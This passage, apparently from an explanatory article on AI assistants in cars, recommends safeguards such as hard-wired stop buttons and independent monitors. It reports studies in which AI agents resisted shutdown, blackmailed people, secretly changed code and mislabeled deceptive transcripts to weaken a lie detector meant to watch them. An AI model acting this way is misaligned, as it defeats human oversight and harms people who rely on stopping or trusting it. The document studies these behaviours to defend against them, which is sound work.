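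Makers can keep a general assistant away from the controls without making it much less useful, since it can choose music and suggest destinations without access to the steering, brakes, headlights or door locks. The rule that Lynk & Co adopted for headlights is a good model for any control that could cause a crash while the car is moving. If an assistant must pass on driving instructions, the maker can limit it to a short list of requests, such as turning or pulling over, and have the driving system check each one as if a passenger had tapped it on the screen.

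The stopping mechanism should also work without the AI's cooperation. *SURVIVAL* supports this principle, which Chin recommends for agents in general. Resistance blocked the necessary step in 24 percent of runs when the agent had to act for it to happen, and in about 16 percent when the step would happen unless the agent intervened. Agents intervened more often in the second case, though, so a car's brake controller should accept a stop request directly and give the driving system no way to cancel it. This is another advantage of a stop button with its own wiring.

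In training, a scoring system can also treat a passenger's request to stop as a successful end to the trip, so that the AI loses nothing by obeying. Telling a model not to harm people is worth doing, but it was not enough in the tests. Chin reports that further training by Anthropic reduced the blackmail rate in one test from 65 to 19 percent, and that more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. But Anthropic also found other harmful behavior in new tests, including secret changes to computer code, so fixing one behavior does not prove that the underlying tendency is gone.

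The monitor should not be another copy of the model it monitors. In *SURVAIVAL*, some agents labeled transcripts to train a lie detector. They mislabeled deceptive transcripts as honest in 21 percent of runs when the detector would monitor the agent itself, compared with 7 percent when it would monitor another agent or a person. A simple collision checker that calculates stopping distances does not have this bias, and engineers can keep its logs where the driving model can't change them.
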